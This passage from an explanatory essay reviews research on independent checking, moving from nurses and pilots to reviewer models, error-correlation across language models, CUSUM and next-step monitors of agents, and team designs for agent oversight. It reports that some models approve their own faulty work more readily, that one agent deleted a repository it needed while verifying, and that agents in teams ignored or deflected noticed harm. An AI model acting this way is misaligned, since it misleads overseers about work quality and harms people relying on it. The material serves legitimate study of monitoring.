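| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Of the 100 errors in 1,000 that one checker misses, the other catches |
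|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 0 |

When the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors get past both checkers as when their misses are independent. Shared noise similarly reduced detection in Fleming and Daw's model.

Priming raises the correlation between the two nurses' errors, because the second nurse hears the first nurse's wrong answer and then looks for signs that it is right. Their errors can still be correlated when they check separately, because both may misread the same unclear label and some errors are hard for anyone to see.

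The formula also assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If two checkers rely on each other and each misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% of errors will get past both of them. The pair would then do worse than one careful person, who misses 10%.

In a randomised simulation published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, using either single checks or independent double-checks. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had done as well as a nurse alone and their misses had been independent, pairs would have caught about 89%. Under the formula, a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses would account for the shortfall.

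Shared blind spots were probably not the only cause. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, which suggests that they relied on the second nurse. Double-checking did not significantly improve their detection rate (67% of errors, compared with 73% alone). Experienced nurses caught 83% of errors with double-checking, compared with 63% alone. Independent checking can therefore work, but its benefit depends on who does it. Planted errors in a simulation may also be easier to find than errors on a busy ward.

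### Features of an effective check

The evidence suggests that a check is more likely to work when it has a scheduled trigger and when the checker looks at the source itself, has not already seen the answer, and is free to object. Only withholding the answer has support from a randomised comparison, and that support is partial. The evidence for the other features comes mainly from how checks fail in practice.

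A check with a scheduled trigger does not depend on anyone feeling suspicious. In 10 of the 13 cases where a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, someone corrected the omission, probably because the other pilot expected the checklist at that stage. Many pilots switch on the taxi light after receiving clearance to land, as a reminder that they have been cleared, but this works only if they look at the switch later. Berman saw one pilot who made the reminder reliable by always checking the switch at 500 feet.

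The checker also has to look at the switch, gauge or label itself instead of relying on memory or someone else's report. Pointing at each item slows the pilot down and draws both pilots' attention to it. Requiring a specific reading as the response can also help, because a pilot can say "checked" from memory but has to read the gauge to give the current cabin pressure. Dismukes and Berman recommend separate responses for items with several parts, because some pilots answered a challenge about the hydraulics after looking at the switches but not the pressure gauges.

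A second nurse can avoid being primed by the first nurse's answer by calculating the dose from the doctor's order before comparing it with the syringe. Koyama and colleagues note that in the simulation with 43 pairs, independent checks caught both the wrong dose and the wrong drug more often than primed checks did. However, the nurses were not randomly assigned to a method, so the more careful pairs may have chosen to check independently.

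Finally, a checker who notices an error has to be willing to say so. Some captains begin a flight by telling the first officer that they expect to make errors and that the first officer's job is to point them out. This gives a junior colleague permission to object before any error occurs. Dismukes and Berman recommend the practice, but they did not test whether first officers then catch more of their captains' errors.

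## Second checkers for language-model agents

A developer can add a second checker to an agent by writing a prompt or a short program, whereas an airline has to train and pay another pilot. The table shows what different checkers would look at in the invoice task.

| Checker | What it sees | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model | The request, the changed files and perhaps the trajectory | The work with its own reading of the request |
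| A next-step monitor | The steps so far | The latest step with a predicted one |
| A rule-based monitor | Tool calls and timings | The agent's behaviour with fixed limits |
| A program that runs the work | The output of the repaired code | A recomputed total with the correct one |

### Reviewing finished work

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. Some told the agent to check, either at the start or during the task. Others reopened the work when the agent tried to finish. Four used a separate reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with an empty context. The reviewer could run its own checks on the agent's files but could not change them, and it sent its findings back to the agent. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, across seven coding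 models.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Reopening the work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The reviewer added at most 25% to the cost. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish added about 50–75%.

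These gains are net of any good work that checking spoiled, so they do not measure how often the reviewer raised false alarms. Checking can do damage. In one task, an agent told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed a component it needed. The agent failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

The priming of nurses suggests that a reviewer should not start from the agent's own claims. Reviewers that worked from the task alone did better in three of four comparisons, but the differences were only one or two points. The same reviewer checked every agent, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a fresh context from that of a different model.

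Song (2026) varied both in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The first reviewer below saw the finished text and the conversation in which the model wrote it. The other reviewers saw only the finished text.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
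| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

A fresh session did not find more errors. On a score that combines the two columns, none of the other reviewers differed significantly from the fresh session. But GPT-5.4 and the fresh session found partly different errors. One review by each together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews together found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

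If the two models' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors. The shortfall implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. All these figures depend on a program that matched reports to planted errors, and nobody audited its matches by hand. The program also counted correct reports of other defects as false alarms.

Reviewers do much worse on errors that agents have already failed to notice. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents projects of 20 successive requests, each building on the code from the last. They took 109 faulty pieces of work by each of ten models, paired every piece with a correct version by the same model, and had all ten models review them. Reviewers could write and run tests. The sensitivity and criterion below follow from the published rates.

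| Reviewer | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 8% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45% | 42% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 58% | 0.0 | −0.2 |

GPT-6 Astra rejected far more of the faulty work than Claude Opus 5.5, but only because it rejected most work of either kind.

Like pilots' incident reports, this sample leaves out the errors the author caught early, so it understates what a reviewer could find in earlier-stage work. A weak reviewer can also be useful if its false alarms do little harm. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left it correct. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer also gave the agent specific findings it could check, rather than only a verdict.

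Some models also favoured their own work, although nothing in the files identified the author. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own faulty work, compared with 37–52% of other models'. They rejected 14–34% of their own correct work, compared with 45–61% of other models'. They therefore applied a more lenient criterion to their own work, whether it was right or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller bias, accepting 91% of its own faulty work and 75% of others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear bias. Epoch AI's staff had seen a similar preference in their tests.

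### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the checker avoids self-preference, but the two models may still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

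Suppose a checker approves any answer that matches its own and is itself wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker would approve 30% of the first model's errors. If their wrong answers were random, it would approve only 17%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate checkers may therefore be less independent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct.

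Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. With n judges and an average correlation r,

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

At a correlation of 0.21 between judges, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges could provide more than about 4.8 (1/0.21). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel drawn from seven model families levelled off at the equivalent of 2.3–3.1 independent judges.

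A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that model's answer. Models that were wrong about a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

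The correlation also appears between judges of different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found it between language models and models built to make such judgements. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) links stronger dependence between models to judges approving more wrong answers.

A designer can measure how much two models' errors overlap by testing both on examples with known answers, instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking. The gain from the second stage ranged from 3 points, where the two models' errors were most alike, to 10 points, where they were least alike. This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive,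 because it comes from only six arrangements.

### Predicting the next step

*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes MASC, a system for monitoring teams of agents that take turns. MASC checks every step as it happens, whereas a reviewer usually waits until the work is finished.

1. An encoder converts the task, the agents' roles and their outputs so far into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
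2. A language model with a small trained layer predicts the embedding of the next step from this history.
3. After the agent acts, MASC measures the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings.
4. It also compares the prediction with a prototype, a learned embedding of a typical normal step. This gives it a stable reference early in a task, when there is little history.
5. If the combined score passes a threshold, a correcting agent rereads the output and keeps or replaces it before the next agent sees it.

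The score is

α × (distance between predicted and actual)² + β × (1 − similarity of predicted and prototype)

where α and β set the weight of each part. Suppose both are 1, the prediction is (0.8, 0.6) and the prototype is (1, 0). The similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.8, which adds 0.2 to the score. If the actual step is (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.08 and the score is 0.28. If it is (−0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 2.0 and the score is 2.2. A threshold of 1 would flag only the second step. The prototype term does not involve the actual step at all, so only the distance can reveal that the agent departed from the prediction.

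MASC learns from normal steps, without error labels. On Who&When, the collection of failed runs described earlier, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on runs by hand-built teams and 0.76 on runs by automatically generated ones. The best classifiers trained on labelled errors reached 0.73 and 0.67. MASC identified the exact step that was wrong in about one run in five.

Who&When contains no successful runs, so these results cannot show how often MASC would interrupt one. A detector can also score well on such tests without using the content of the steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was correct for 67–96% of the failures in their data.

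Adding MASC to four kinds of agent team raised average accuracy on six sets of questions and programming problems by about 1.3 points. On one set of school mathematics problems, it raised the average for three kinds of team by 2.5 points. When two weaker detectors triggered corrections instead, accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the gain may be a different size for current agents.

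MASC would probably have trouble detecting the slip in the invoice task. Commands that edit `quote/tax.py` and `invoice/tax.py` are nearly identical, so their embeddings would be too. Shen and colleagues found that wrong steps looked much like normal ones out of context.

### Adding up small surprises

An agent can also go wrong gradually, with no single step unusual enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor, a statistical method from 1954, adds up small departures from normal:

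new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + surprise − allowance)

Surprise is how far a step's prediction error exceeds its usual level, in standard deviations. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. In this invented example, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds above 2.5.

| Step | Surprise | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
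| 5 | 1.3 | 2.8 (alarm) |

If surprise follows a bell curve, a normal step scores 1.4 or more about 8% of the time, so none of these steps is unusual on its own. The sum works like the running total in the drift-diffusion model, except that it cannot fall below zero, so a long run of normal steps doesn't delay a later alarm.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built such a monitor from data that software can record with little overhead: a numerical fingerprint of each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details such as the tool used and the time taken. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's data. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each kind of data and uses the highest. Dubey set the threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs would cross it, then injected failures into real agent runs.

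| Injected failure | Share caught, across sets of runs |
|---|---|
| Repeating actions in a loop | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| A change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| A malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in behaviour much better than errors in content. It might miss a wrong diagnosis if the agent pursued it without changing its behaviour. The monitor also needs time. Its advantage over a method that judges each step separately was 9 percentage points when a run had at most three steps left after the failure began, and 40 points when it had nine or more.

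Dubey also found that the monitor must be calibrated on the same kind of agent it will watch. After calibration on one model, it flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89.

A language model acting as judge caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every change of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted information, while the CUSUM monitor caught all of these in the same set of runs. Two checkers that work differently can therefore catch failures the other misses, even if neither is very good alone.

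### Running the work

Dubey's simplest checks worked better than the monitor. One recomputed the agent's reported total from its tool results. Another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call.

| Check | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

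On 120 later runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. The check for required calls directly addresses lapses such as the forgotten refund test, but it works only if someone can list the required calls in advance. Neither check can detect a plausible but wrong number from a tool.

The checks also helped agents repair their errors. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. Trying again without feedback fixed 16% of the runs. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45%, and adding the details fixed 36%. Across all 120 runs, the best method raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without causing any correct run to fail.

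Tests are a less reliable check when the agent writes them. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting faulty work. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, only 30–56% of their test sets accepted a correct human-written program. If an agent misunderstands a request, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding, so the faulty program passes them.

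External tests help more. Cuadron and Gupta used the original developers' hidden tests to tell agents only that "verification failed", and gave them one chance to repair the work. The average share of 20-request projects that agents completed rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also increased the share of projects in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3–9 points. In a related test, wrongly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct work removed most of the benefit.

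### Handing over to a person

A monitor can also stop the agent and ask a person to take over. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a small rule-based monitor that does so when an agent repeats the same call, takes too long, or faces a task too complex for it. The person receives a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped.

Xu reports that the success rate rose from 75.8% of 512 runs without the monitor to 83.6% of 517 runs with it. Handovers cannot explain these roughly 40 extra successes, because the monitor handed over only three times and only one of those runs succeeded. The runs also averaged 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it, far too short for a language model to have done the work. The experiment is therefore not evidence that such a monitor helps real agents.

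*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes an agent that relies on its users to detect errors. The agent has served more than 11,000 users at Georgia Tech, who often asked it to correct what it had recorded about them. A second layer of software then identifies which part of the agent's process needs revision and updates the agent's knowledge. In Sellen and Norman's terms, this software helps with identification and recovery.

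### Who is responsible in a team of agents

When several agents share a task, each may leave checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another.

In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents could not meet both goals. A low detection rate therefore partly reflects a choice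 between goals and is not always an error. The researchers also recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the missed cases and tried to fix the program.

Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should fix it. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

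Srinivasan and colleagues tried many natural remedies that did not reliably close the gap. They tested review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager, each with ordinary and safety-focused instructions. They also tried telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The table gives the average improvements over the basic team for other arrangements, across all five models.

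| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document did not lead agents to test more or notice more problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' decisions more cautious. Only using the lead and the document together worked reliably across models. The lead alone gave uneven results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and the document alone gave modest results.

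The second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The gaps were smaller, at 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12–17 for the others. The combination again did best, bringing every model except Opus 4.6 within a few points of a single agent. On average, the lead alone made little difference. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group take less responsibility for acting, therefore explains the sepsis result well but this one less well.

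In a third test, teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored worse on ethics than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised their score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random, so the designs caused the differences in outcome. The explanation is less certain because they only observed testing, noticing and fixing, and because another Claude model labelled those behaviours with access to each run's outcome. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

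The safety lead resembles the monitoring pilot, who is explicitly assigned to watch the whole flight. Unlike a first officer who hesitates to correct a captain, the safety lead can change the work directly. Programmers who reviewed one another's work had neither an assigned duty to watch the whole program nor authority over it. But Berman's crews missed most deviations even with a monitoring pilot, so assigning the role is not enough if the monitor does not look. Much of the safety lead's benefit also came with more testing of the complete program.

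### Matching checks to the stakes

Checking every step thoroughly would take a lot of resources and could often interrupt good work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by people from companies, universities and civil society, argues that agents need automated monitoring while they work because their actions can directly cause harm. The monitor would flag unusual behaviour and either stop the agent or alert a person.

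The report proposes stronger checks as the stakes of an agent's actions rise, as those actions become harder to reverse, and as the agent becomes able to do more. Handling sensitive financial data, for example, has higher stakes than summarising a document. An agent can undo most actions in a test environment but not a payment, a deletion or a message already sent. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. Because no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

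The paper acknowledges that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. It proposes a framework for deciding where to check, but the framework is not evidence that a particular monitor works.

The stakes also affect whether to act on an alarm. With about six false alarms for each real one, as in the earlier base-rate example, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents more than six times as much harm as a needless stop causes. Editing the wrong file in a test copy may not be that harmful, because the agent can easily restore the file. Emailing incorrect invoices to thousands of customers probably would be, and the kind of rollback that rescued Dubey's agents could not recall the emails.
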